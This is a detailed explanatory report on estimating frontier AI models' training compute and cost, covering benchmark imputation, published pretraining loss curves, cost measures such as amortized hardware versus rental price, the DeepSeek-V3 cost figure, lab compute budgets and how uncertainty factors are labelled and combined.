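| Llama 3 family: largest model | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 times too high |

The average error is a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. Five of the seven estimates are too high, including the worst one, for DeepSeek-V2, which probably got more performance out of each FLOP than the reference models did. The largest Llama model appears twice, with estimates of 2.6 × 10^25 and 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Its scores were the same both times, so the estimates differ only because the reference set included different models.

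An error of 2.2 is large compared with the differences between the models people want to compare. The seven imputed figures in Epoch AI's list of large models range only from 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP (Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro) to 6.4 × 10^25 (GPT-4.5). The estimates for GPT-4 Turbo (2.2 × 10^25) and GPT-4o (3.8 × 10^25) are too close to show which model took more compute.

Imputation is probably also less accurate in real use than in this test. All the models in the test had published compute figures, and the largest took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Closed models may be trained with different data and methods, and an estimate above 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP extends the curves beyond any model in the test. One outside check is available for a closed model, Claude 3 Opus. Imputation gave 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, while Epoch AI says the model took about as much compute as GPT-4, which it estimates at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP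 from hardware.

Plotting test scores against compute is circular if some of the compute values were inferred from test scores, and the plot will show a tidy relationship as a result. Epoch AI therefore advises leaving imputed values out of such analyses.

### When a score misleads

Imputation works only if the closed model turns compute into performance about as efficiently as the reference models. Methods improve every year, so a newer model usually needs less compute to reach the same score. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given score threefold a year, the estimate for a model released 18 months after the reference models would be about five times too high. Epoch AI reduces this problem by using only reference models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It gave no figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro because the model came out later than the others, so imputation would probably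 have overstated its compute.

The estimate also requires benchmarks the developer didn't train for. Developers can use training material that closely resembles a popular test, and a test's questions sometimes end up in the training text. Both raise the score without a matching rise in compute. Taking the median protects against one inflated score, but not against a developer that has tuned its model for most of the well-known benchmarks. Scores on a single test can be erratic even without tuning. On a multiple-choice question, a model gets credit only if it gives the right answer more probability than every wrong one, and the probabilities of the wrong answers change unevenly as models grow.

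The method doesn't work for reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering and so use extra compute each time someone uses them. Their higher scores reflect both this extra compute and the training compute spent on reinforcement learning, and the two can't be separated from the score alone. On the invented curve above, a model whose score rose from 90% to 97% because it could think for longer would appear to have taken seven times as much training compute.

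OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but o3 scored much higher on a scale that combines many benchmarks, with 149 to GPT-4o's 127. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its own combined scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before, and that the speedup roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models.

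Epoch AI doesn't impute compute for reasoning models. For o1 and o3, it concludes only that training probably took more than 10^25 FLOP, because OpenAI likely built them on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. Since nearly all leading models now reason before answering, imputation in its original form no longer works for most of the models whose compute is unknown.

### GPT-4.5

GPT-4.5 was not a reasoning model, so imputation should suit it better than most of OpenAI's later releases. Imputation gives 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The cluster size and duration that Epoch AI assumed in its study of OpenAI's spending imply 1.1 × 10^26 to 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP, with a midpoint 3.6 times the imputed figure. Epoch AI's own list gives GPT-4.5 the imputed figure, but a note on Claude Opus 4 groups GPT-4.5 with Grok-3 as "next-generation" models, which suggests a higher one. The list puts Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26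 FLOP, seven times the figure it gives for GPT-4.5.

Chance could explain the gap, since a factor of 3.6 is within the 90% interval for imputation errors. But in Epoch AI's test, the worst underestimate was a factor of 2.1, and all the errors close to 3.6 or larger were overestimates. Algorithmic progress makes the gap harder to explain, because it should have made the estimate for GPT-4.5 too high rather than too low.

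Saturated benchmarks are one candidate. Some tests have errors in their answer keys, so even a perfect model would score below 100%. On the invented curve, a model trained with 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP should score about 97%. If it lost 3% of its correct answers to errors in the key, it would score 94%, which corresponds to about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, a third of the true figure. In a real fit, the reference models would lose points too, but this would correct only part of the error, because the effect is largest at the top of the curve.

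OpenAI may also have got less performance out of each FLOP than Meta did with Llama 3. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) describes scaling laws as fundamentally about how best to divide compute between model size and data. A developer that makes a model very large without enough new text to match gets less performance per FLOP. A model that gets less post-training, as Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 did, also scores lower than its pretraining compute would suggest.

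The hardware estimate could be wrong instead. If OpenAI used only the chips that Epoch AI's later timeline shows at Goodyear, the run took at most about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. If the imputed figure is too low by a factor of 2.2, the average error, the true value is also about 1.4 × 10^26. A total of 1.1 to 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP would fit the scores, the Goodyear timeline and the low end of the original hardware range. That is the simplest explanation, but it depends on how many chips OpenAI used at other sites, which isn't public.

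### The published loss curves

The GPT-4.5 team judged pretraining by loss and gave task benchmarks less weight, according to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*. Loss avoids several problems with test scores, because reinforcement learning and thinking time don't affect it and current models are not close to its limit.

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate a model's loss on a test text. For each token, you take the probability the model gave the correct token, take the negative natural logarithm, and average the results. A probability of 50% contributes 0.69 and a probability of 40% contributes 0.92. Researchers also call this average the log-perplexity.

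OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on November 22, 2026. Pachocki (2026) proposed loss as a shared measure for setting common safety standards across AI companies, and acknowledged that the figures would give competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position. OpenAI measured loss on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, reached 0.761. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the typical (geometric average) probability that the models gave the correct next token rose from 37% to 47%.

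Anthropic responded on December 4 with the losses of its Claude models. It measured them on different data and in different units, so only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported the values and scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

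| Model | Pretraining loss (each company's own scale) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score, so it looks like the bigger model if judged by loss and the smaller one if judged by score. Loss is the better guide to pretraining compute, but an estimate based on it would leave out all the compute used for o3's reinforcement learning.

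The link between loss and capability also changes over time. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied 19 open-weight reasoning models released from January 2025 to July 2026. Among models whose base versions had the same loss, the capability score rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as the best open-weight models improved overall. Ivanov isn't sure that the result holds for closed models, though the OpenAI and Claude figures point in the same direction.

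Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, a sevenfold acceleration. The multiple is uncertain, and 机器之心 gives a range of about 4 to 10. Capability scores didn't speed up to the same extent. In a note of December 5, METR suggested that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, which could explain why loss broke from its trend when capability scores didn't. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes this as a hypothesis that METR has reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

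Anthropic's curve also became steeper, but only by a factor of about 2.4, compared with seven for OpenAI. Loss fell by about 0.018 a year from Claude 1 in March 2023 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. It fell by about 0.043 a year from Mythos Preview in April 2026 (0.250) to Anthropic's strongest internal model in November (0.225). Including that unreleased model raises Anthropic's recent rate, whereas Cotra and Denain left OpenAI's internal model out of their calculation.

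In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user offers a less dramatic explanation for the break in OpenAI's curve. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and when it solved the problem in early 2026, it could apply two years of accumulated research and a lot of unused computing capacity at once. The slow decline in loss before 2026 fits this account. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and that most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training. If gw is right, compute explains some of the acceleration, but we can't tell how much from the curve alone.

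### Why a fall in loss can't be converted into FLOP

The scaling law L ≈ k × C^(−α) seems to offer a direct conversion from loss to compute. But the constant k stays fixed only as long as a developer changes nothing except the amount of compute. When methods and data also improve, a better description is

L ≈ k × (A × C)^(−α)

where A is the number of times further each FLOP goes than it did at the starting date. Loss depends on the product A × C, often called effective compute. A developer that doubles A and one that doubles C get the same loss. An outsider who sees only L can't separate the two, however precisely the developer measured it.

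A calculation for GPT-6.2 Astra shows how much this matters. GPT-4 had a loss of 0.91 and took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and Astra's loss is 0.761. The table below uses the difference to estimate Astra's compute for three values of α. The middle value, 0.05, is close to what the 2020 study of scaling laws measured. The last column assumes, for illustration, that better methods reduced the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of three each year over the roughly 3.7 years between the two models.

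| Exponent α | Astra's compute if methods stayed the same | Astra's compute if methods improved threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP | 2 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 0.05 | 7.5 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 0.03 | 8 × 10^27 FLOP | 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP |

The answers differ by a factor of almost 4,000. Hardware evidence can rule out some of the extremes, such as 8 × 10^27 FLOP, which is more than OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025 could have performed in 90 days. But the remaining range is far wider than the error of benchmark imputation. In the middle row, better methods could account for the whole improvement, and Astra would have needed less compute than GPT-4.

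The same conversion gives implausible growth rates for OpenAI's curve. With methods held constant and α at 0.05, a loss that starts at 0.90 and falls by 0.022 in a year implies 1.6 times as much compute, and a fall of 0.156 implies 45 times as much. OpenAI's fleet grew only about fourfold in 2025. The compute for a single run could still have grown much faster than the fleet, because final runs use only a small part of it, but that pace couldn't last.

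The conversion doesn't settle the dispute over GPT-4.5 either. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's. Starting from Epoch AI's estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4o, an α of 0.05 gives 7 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4.5, close to the benchmark-based estimate. An α of 0.03 gives 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, the low end of the hardware-based range.

Changes in the training data also affect A. OpenAI measures loss on code, and Raschka notes that some pretraining gains may come from choosing how much code to include in the training text. A model trained on more code would predict code better without using more FLOP. The philosopher Toby Ord raised this objection to OpenAI's curve. Ivanov found that switching between code, web text and other material made little difference to the results for downloadable models, which weakens the objection but doesn't rule it out for OpenAI's curve.

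Loss can also change for reasons unrelated to a model's quality. One is the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. If a passage has 25 tokens with an average loss of 0.90, the total loss is 22.5. A tokenizer that splits the same passage into 20 longer tokens would give an average of 1.125 even if the model predicted the passage equally well. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and that OpenAI's loss curve may not correct for this. OpenAI also acknowledged that its test set is small. According to 机器之心, Kaplan lists other choices that can raise the measured loss without making the finished model worse, such as how quickly parameter adjustments shrink toward the end of training.

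Claude models allow a partial check on the conversion. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's loss was 0.279, and Epoch AI puts its compute at 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, based on Anthropic's comments about its cost. Fable 5.2's loss is 0.237. With α at 0.05 and no improvement in methods, that drop would take 26 times as much compute, or about 9 × 10^26 FLOP, but Anthropic has said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26. Fable 5.2 may be an exception, but if it isn't, better methods and data must have made each FLOP at least nine times as effective in less than two years. Kaplan similarly says that algorithmic progress has driven so much of the recent improvement that total training compute is a much weaker indicator of a model's capabilities than its loss is.

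## Estimating what a training run costs

Developers sometimes mention what a model cost even when they disclose nothing else about its training, and Epoch AI has used a few such remarks to estimate training compute in FLOP. More often, analysts estimate the cost from the number of chips and the hours they ran. Either way, they need to know what "cost" covers. Estimates for GPT-4 range from $40 million for using the chips to $800 million for buying them.

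Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, laid the foundation for most later estimates by comparing three measures:

- **Amortized hardware plus energy** is the part of the chips' purchase price assigned to the final training run, plus the electricity.
- **Cloud rental price** is what the same chip-hours would cost to rent.
- **Full development cost** adds experiments and failed attempts to the final run, as well as the pay of the researchers and engineers.

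### One run under the first two measures

A developer still has its chips after a training run, but they are worth less, because newer chips do more computing per dollar. Cottier and colleagues assume that a chip's value falls by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, so hardware bought for $100 is worth about $72 a year later. The cost of a run is the value that the chips lose while they work on it:

hardware cost ≈ V × (H / 8,760) × 0.32

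where V is the value of one chip when training starts, H is the number of chip-hours and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. The factor 0.32 is 0.14 multiplied by the natural logarithm of 10. It slightly overstates the loss over a full year, which is 28%, but the difference is negligible for runs of a few months.

The table applies this to GPT-4 and to BLOOM-176B, an open model from the BigScience collaboration, whose chip-hours are public. Both used Nvidia A100s. The chip sold for $15,000 in 2020. Including the rest of the server multiplies that by about 1.66, and networking between servers by a further 1.23, for a total of $30,600 per chip. Under the study's dating rules, both runs started about 1.7 years after the A100 became available, when it had kept 58% of its value. The GPT-4 column uses the leaked figure of 25,000 chips and the middle of the 90-to-100-day range.

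| Step | BLOOM-176B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 1.16 million | 57 million |
| Value per chip at the start of training | $17,700 | $17,700 |
| Value lost during the run | $0.76 million | $37 million |
| Electricity | $0.07 million | $3 million |
| **Amortized hardware plus energy** | **$0.83 million** | **$40 million** |
| **Cloud rental at $1.71 per chip-hour** | **$1.99 million** | **$97 million** |

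The electricity row is based on a peak draw of 0.8 kW per chip, including its share of the server, an average draw of 75% of that peak, and a price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The rental price is implied by the $1.99 million that Cottier and colleagues calculated for BLOOM. The simplified steps reproduce their amortized figures of $0.8 million for BLOOM and $40 million for GPT-4. The $97 million rental figure for GPT-4 is only an illustration, since OpenAI had a special arrangement with Microsoft and may have paid much less per hour.

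Rental prices came out about twice as high as amortized costs on average across the study's models. A cloud company's price covers buildings, maintenance, staff and profit, which the amortized measure leaves out. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that servers make up only 60% of the total cost of ownership of a typical one-gigawatt AI data center, which costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. The amortized measure also leaves out the value that chips lose while they sit idle.

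Cottier and colleagues could check their method against only two models whose computing resources and cost were both known. BLOOM's whole project cost about €3 million, and the final run used 37% of the project's energy, which suggests that run cost about $1.2 million, between the rental and amortized estimates. Training OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3, took 793.5 hours on a cluster that its developers priced at $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million. For that model, the rental estimate of $1.5 million was 25% too low and the amortized estimate of $0.7 million was 65% too low.

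The study recommends the amortized measure for frontier models because their developers usually own their chips or negotiate private prices. That advice fits Google and Meta better than OpenAI, which rented nearly all its compute in 2024. For a company that rents, the rental price is closer to what it spent, provided the analyst can guess the discount. Cottier and colleagues found that cloud providers' quotes could be far below their listed prices, so they used the price for a three-year commitment even for shorter runs.

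### How fast costs grew

To measure the trend, Cottier and colleagues started with 276 models that were released between October 2015 and the end of 2023 and had training compute estimates. They kept the 41 that were among the ten most compute-intensive when they came out. The amortized cost of training these models grew 2.4-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Costs based on rental prices grew 2.5-fold a year, which suggests that the growth rate depends little on how cost is measured.

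The treatment of Google's chips mattered more. Google doesn't sell its TPUs, so the study valued a chip of each generation at about $5,000, the average of an estimated manufacturing cost and the price of a comparable Nvidia chip. Without the models trained on TPUs, costs grew about threefold a year, but that result rests on only 22 models. The depreciation rate made little difference. Faster depreciation makes each hour of training more expensive but lowers the chips' value when training starts, and the two effects partly cancel.

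Individual estimates are much less reliable than the trend. For a model trained on Nvidia chips, Cottier and colleagues put the 90% interval at 0.3 to 4 times the central estimate. The $40 million estimate for GPT-4 therefore has an interval of $12 million to $160 million. For models trained on TPUs, the interval is 0.2 to 5 times the central estimate.

On average, AI chips made up 44% of the amortized cost, other server parts 29%, networking 17% and energy 9%. Electricity is a small part of the cost, but the available supply can limit how large a cluster gets.

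### Adding experiments and staff

Cottier and colleagues calculated the full development cost for only four models: GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. They multiplied the compute of the final run by a factor of 1.2 to 4, with a median of 2.2, to cover everything else. They based the factor mainly on OPT-175B, whose developers put the total at roughly twice the largest run, and on BLOOM, where smaller models took about 63% of the compute.

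Staff costs were harder to estimate. For most of the models, the study took the number of contributors listed in each model's paper, assumed that a typical contributor spent 20% of their time on the project, and multiplied by median pay of $330,000, including equity. GPT-3 had 25 listed contributors, GPT-4 had 284 and Gemini Ultra had 941. Staff made up 29% to 49% of the total cost, hardware 47% to 64% and energy 2% to 6%. Without equity, the staff share drops to 19% to 33%. GPT-4's hardware cost $90 million over its whole development, so the range of hardware shares implies a total of roughly $140 million to $190 million.

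Staff costs have probably fallen as a share of the total since then. Epoch AI used press reports of Anthropic's projections for 2025, which showed a loss of $5.2 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion, and therefore expenses of about $9.7 billion. Compute for training ($4.1 billion) and serving customers ($2.7 billion) made up 70% of those projected expenses, leaving at most 30% for staff and everything else. This share is for a whole company and the earlier ones are for single models, but compute budgets have been growing so fast that pay would have had to multiply to keep its share.

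### Estimates since 2024

Cottier and colleagues projected that the most expensive publicly announced training run would cost $1 billion by the start of 2027. Figures published since then are lower, though they don't cover the newest models. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost around $500 million to train and that GPT-4.5 cost slightly less.

These later figures are not comparable with GPT-4's $40 million. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours to train, which puts $500 million at about $2 an hour. That is a normal rental price, so the matching figure for GPT-4 is the $97 million in the table. On that basis, the cost grew about fivefold between March 2023 and July 2025, or roughly twofold a year. That is a little slower than the study's trend, but both costs are too uncertain to show a slowdown. Using $40 million for GPT-4 would instead give growth of almost threefold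 a year.

For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI multiplied its assumed cluster size and duration by a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per H100-hour. The low values of all three inputs give a cost of $130 million and the high values give $1.2 billion, with a geometric midpoint of about $390 million. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in April 2024 that developers were likely to spend close to $1 billion on a single training run that year. OpenAI probably trained GPT-4.5 in 2024, but the run would have cost that much only near the top of Epoch AI's range.

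### DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million

The best-known cost figure for any model, DeepSeek's $5.576 million for DeepSeek-V3, is often misunderstood. DeepSeek calculated it in the model's technical report by multiplying 2.788 million H800 chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. In early 2025, after its reasoning model R1 had made the company famous, many commentators compared this number with the billions that American companies were spending on AI.

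DeepSeek stated in its technical report that the figure covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. The figure estimates what the final run would have cost on rented cloud hardware, although DeepSeek used its own cluster. The other measures give quite different costs for the same run.

| Measure | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|
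| Amortized hardware plus energy | about $3 million |
| Cloud rental price (DeepSeek's figure) | $5.6 million |
| Rental price including experiments, at 1.2 to 4 times the final run | $7 million to $22 million |
| Buying the 2,048 chips with servers and networking | about $88 million |

Only the second row comes from DeepSeek. The first and last rows assume $43,000 per chip, including its share of the server and network, and the first also assumes that training started a year and a half after the chips became available. The third row applies the factor from Cottier and colleagues. That factor may be too low, since final runs accounted for only 12.3% of R&D compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. At those shares, a $5.6 million run would imply an R&D compute budget of $25 million to $45 million, though part of that would have gone to other models.

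Critics of the $5.6 million figure objected mainly to what it left out. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had spent about $1.6 billion on servers. That estimate suggests that building a company like DeepSeek takes far more than $5.6 million, but it doesn't contradict the figure for the run, because the same servers also trained other models, ran experiments and served customers. The reported chip-hours probably also leave out time lost to crashes, but including it might add only 10% or 20%, which is small compared with the gap between $5.6 million and $1.6 billion.

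A fair comparison uses the same measure for both models. At $2 an hour, the 30.84 million chip-hours that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B would cost $62 million, 11 times DeepSeek's figure. In an essay about DeepSeek, Amodei put the cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at a few tens of millions of dollars. DeepSeek-V3 therefore cost perhaps a fifth to a tenth as much as models of similar quality released several months earlier. Comparing one company's final run with another's whole budget makes the advantage look a hundred times larger or more.

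### OpenAI's compute budget in 2024

The same confusion is possible for American developers, and Epoch AI's breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 spending shows how large the gap is. Press reports based on investor documents put the spending at $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research compute "amortized" over several years. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separates training from research, so Epoch AI combined them. It assumed the $1 billion was one year's share of a $2 billion research cost spread over two years, which brings total R&D compute to $5 billion.

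Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training runs for models that OpenAI released from the second quarter of 2024 through the first quarter of 2025, a window that allows for the delay between training and release. It based the GPT-4.5 estimate on the model's training cluster, as described above. For the other models, it converted a range of FLOP into dollars using standard assumptions about utilization and rental price. Its range for GPT-4o was 1 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP, or roughly $16 million to $79 million at 35% utilization and $2 an hour. Its range for Sora Turbo, a video model, was 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP. For the reasoning models o1 and o3, Epoch AI assumed that post-training took 1% to 30% of the base model's compute.

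Final runs took about $480 million, or 9.6% of R&D compute spending, and most of that went to GPT-4.5. If GPT-4.5 cost $130 million instead of $390 million, the share falls to about 4%. If it cost $1.2 billion, an extreme case, the share rises to about a quarter.

The investor documents are weaker evidence than audited accounts. OpenAI shared them in September 2024, so the last quarter was a projection. Epoch AI gives two reasons to think the totals are about right. OpenAI had revenue of around $3.7 billion that year and lost a lot of money, which fits compute spending of roughly $6 billion. Inference spending of $1.8 billion would also leave a plausible margin of about 50% on that revenue.

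The accounting of research compute is less certain. If OpenAI spread the cost over four years instead of two, R&D compute was $7 billion and final runs were about 7% of it. If the $1 billion was the year's cost, R&D compute was $4 billion and final runs were 12% of it. The figures also leave out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products, but that affects only the inference part.

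### Anthropic's spending in 2026

*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) estimates that Anthropic spent just under $10 billion on compute and infrastructure from July through September 2026, an annualized rate of almost $40 billion. That is more in one quarter than OpenAI spent on compute in all of 2024. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023, and its spending has grown about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI.

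The annualized figure is one quarter's spending multiplied by four, and because spending is growing so fast, it is well above what Anthropic spent over the previous twelve months. It is also a poor guide to the cost of a single model. If Anthropic still spent 60% of its compute budget on training and research, as in the 2025 figures, and final runs took a tenth of that, as at OpenAI in 2024, all its final runs together would have cost about $600 million in the quarter. Both shares could have changed substantially, because agents that work for customers all day use a lot of inference.

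Epoch AI used a rate of $1.95 per H100-equivalent per hour for Anthropic's earlier spending. At that rate, $10 billion would rent about 2.3 million H100-equivalents for the quarter, nearly twice the 1.19 million that Epoch AI estimated for the end of 2025. The true number may be lower, since "infrastructure" can cover more than renting chips, or higher if Anthropic pays a lower rate for TPUs and Trainiums.

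Anthropic has published some figures on how it divides its compute. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes that the public should be able to track three things: compute allocation, how much AI research AI does itself, and how well people oversee AI agents. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that in the week of July 13 to 20, safety work took about 6% of the company's AI R&D compute and AI-driven research about 12%.

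These are shares of R&D compute, so converting them into dollars requires an assumption about how much of the total is R&D. If R&D is 60% of the total, as in 2025, the 6% would be worth about $360 million a quarter. A single week may also be unrepresentative, particularly if a large training run was starting or ending. Outsiders can't tell from either share how much compute went to a final training run.

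### From a remark about cost to FLOP

An analyst who knows the cost of a run but not its chips can work backward:

C = (cost / price per chip-hour) × 3,600 × p × u

where C, p and u are the training compute, peak speed and utilization from the hardware method, and 3,600 converts hours into seconds. For an H100 at $2 an hour and 35% utilization, one dollar buys about 6.3 × 10^17 FLOP, and $10 million buys 6.3 × 10^24.

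Epoch AI used this kind of reasoning for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Comments from Anthropic suggested the model cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. If that means $20 million to $90 million, the formula gives 1.3 × 10^25 to 5.7 × 10^25 FLOP. If Anthropic paid $1.50 an hour and reached 50% utilization, each dollar would buy almost twice as much compute, and the top of the range would be 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's published range is 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, and its point estimate of 3.4 × 10^25 is close to the geometric midpoint.

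That range is wide mostly because the phrase is vague, but the bigger danger is that the speaker meant a different measure of cost. If Anthropic meant the amortized cost of hardware, each dollar bought about twice as much compute as at rental prices. If it included failed runs and experiments, the final run used fewer FLOP than the formula gives. Executives also have a motive to choose a measure that makes their own company look efficient or a competitor's achievement look ordinary.

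Epoch AI estimated from benchmark scores that Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and cited Amodei's comment that the model cost "a few $10M's to train" only as supporting evidence. At the standard rate, that much compute costs about $57 million, which is consistent with the comment. This is weak support, because any estimate between about 1.3 × 10^25 and 5.7 × 10^25 FLOP would have been equally consistent.

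Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, is the most direct case, because Epoch AI could divide a known training cost by the price of the cloud provider Scaleway. The result was 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which would cost about $17 million at the standard rate. The remaining weakness is the price, since Mistral may have negotiated a discount. With a 30% discount, the same money would have bought about 1.4 times as many chip-hours, and the true figure would be about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

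A compute estimate derived from a reported cost can't then serve as evidence about that cost. Epoch AI estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's training compute at 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP from a remark that the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, so multiplying the estimate by a price per FLOP would give back that cost.

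## How uncertainty is measured and combined

Nearly every estimate of training compute or cost is a product of several uncertain numbers. Errors in a product multiply, so analysts state them as factors. For example, "within a factor of 3" of 2 × 10^25 FLOP means between 6.7 × 10^24 and 6 × 10^25 FLOP. Plus-or-minus ranges work badly for errors this large. If an estimate could be three times too low, the range would have to be plus or minus 200%, which extends below zero.

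The middle of such a range is the geometric mean, which is the square root of the product of the low and high values. Cottier and colleagues used it to value Google's TPU v4, which they estimated at between $2,203 and $12,119. The geometric mean is about $5,200, a factor of 2.3 from either end. The ordinary average, $7,161, is more than three times the low estimate, while the high estimate is only 1.7 times the average.

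### Epoch AI's confidence labels

Epoch AI gives each entry in its database one of three labels. It defines each label as a 90% interval, a range meant to contain the true value nine times in ten.

| Label | 90% factor | Interval around 10^25 FLOP | Factor with even odds | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 | 3.3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25 | 1.6 | Specific technical details from the developer |
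| Likely | 10 | 10^24 to 10^26 | 2.6 | A detailed leak, or the size of a known data center |
| Speculative | about 31 | 3.2 × 10^23 to 3.1 × 10^26 | 4.1 | The compute of other models with similar abilities |

The even-odds column assumes that the errors are log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. Under that assumption, a "speculative" figure has a 50% chance of being within a factor of about 4 of the true value.

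In the definitions that Our World in Data reproduces, one example of a "confident" estimate is based on a developer's disclosure that it trained a model on 30,000 H100s for 45 days. At 30% to 50% utilization, that is 3.5 × 10^25 to 5.8 × 10^25 FLOP, a range that extends only a factor of 1.3 either side of its middle. "Confident" is the narrowest label, so even a compute figure that the developer published is given an uncertainty of a factor of 3.

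A label can also be wide for reasons unrelated to compute, because it describes whichever is most uncertain of the recorded training compute, parameter count and training data size. A model with well-documented compute but a guessed dataset size would therefore get a wide label.

Epoch AI labels the GPT-4 estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP speculative. A factor of 31 either way gives a range from 6.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about twice GPT-3's compute, to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP, more than Grok 4's. Nearly all of that uncertainty is about the leaked chip count and training duration.

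Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP uses different labels from the database: "high-precision", "low-precision" and "speculative". GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are both "low-precision", although the stated range for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26, is only a factor of 3 either side of the estimate, which would count as "confident" in the database. Claude Opus 4 is "speculative" at 1.5 × 10^26, but its notes give a probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. Applying the database's factor of 31 for "speculative" would give a range of 4.8 × 10^24 to 4.7 × 10^27. When the notes on an entry give a range, it is a better guide to the uncertainty than the label.

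According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the 90% definition dates from an update before May 2025. Entries older than the update may follow an earlier meaning unless staff have reviewed them. Short descriptions also tend to leave out the 90%. Epoch AI's page for the database describes "speculative" records as accurate within a factor of 30, and Ritchie writes that the estimates can be off by as much as that. Under the formal definition, one in ten speculative estimates should be off by more.

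### Combining the errors in one estimate

Suppose an analyst has 90% factors of 1.6 for the number of chips, 1.35 for the duration and 1.3 for utilization. If the three errors are independent and log-normal, the factor F for the product is

ln F = √((ln f₁)² + (ln f₂)² + (ln f₃)²)

where f₁, f₂ and f₃ are the three factors.

| Input | 90% factor | Logarithm | Logarithm squared |
|---|---|---|---|
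| Chip count | 1.6 | 0.470 | 0.221 |
| Duration | 1.35 | 0.300 | 0.090 |
| Utilization | 1.3 | 0.262 | 0.069 |
| Sum | | 1.032 | 0.380 |

If the errors are independent, their combined logarithm is the square root of 0.380, or 0.616, which corresponds to a factor of about 1.85. If every input were at the edge of its interval in the same direction, the logarithms would add up to 1.032, a factor of 2.8. Around a central estimate of 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP, a factor of 1.85 gives a range of 1.2 × 10^26 to 4.3 × 10^26, and a factor of 2.8 gives 8.2 × 10^25 to 6.5 × 10^26. Independent errors rarely all point the same way, so the narrower range is the right 90% interval.

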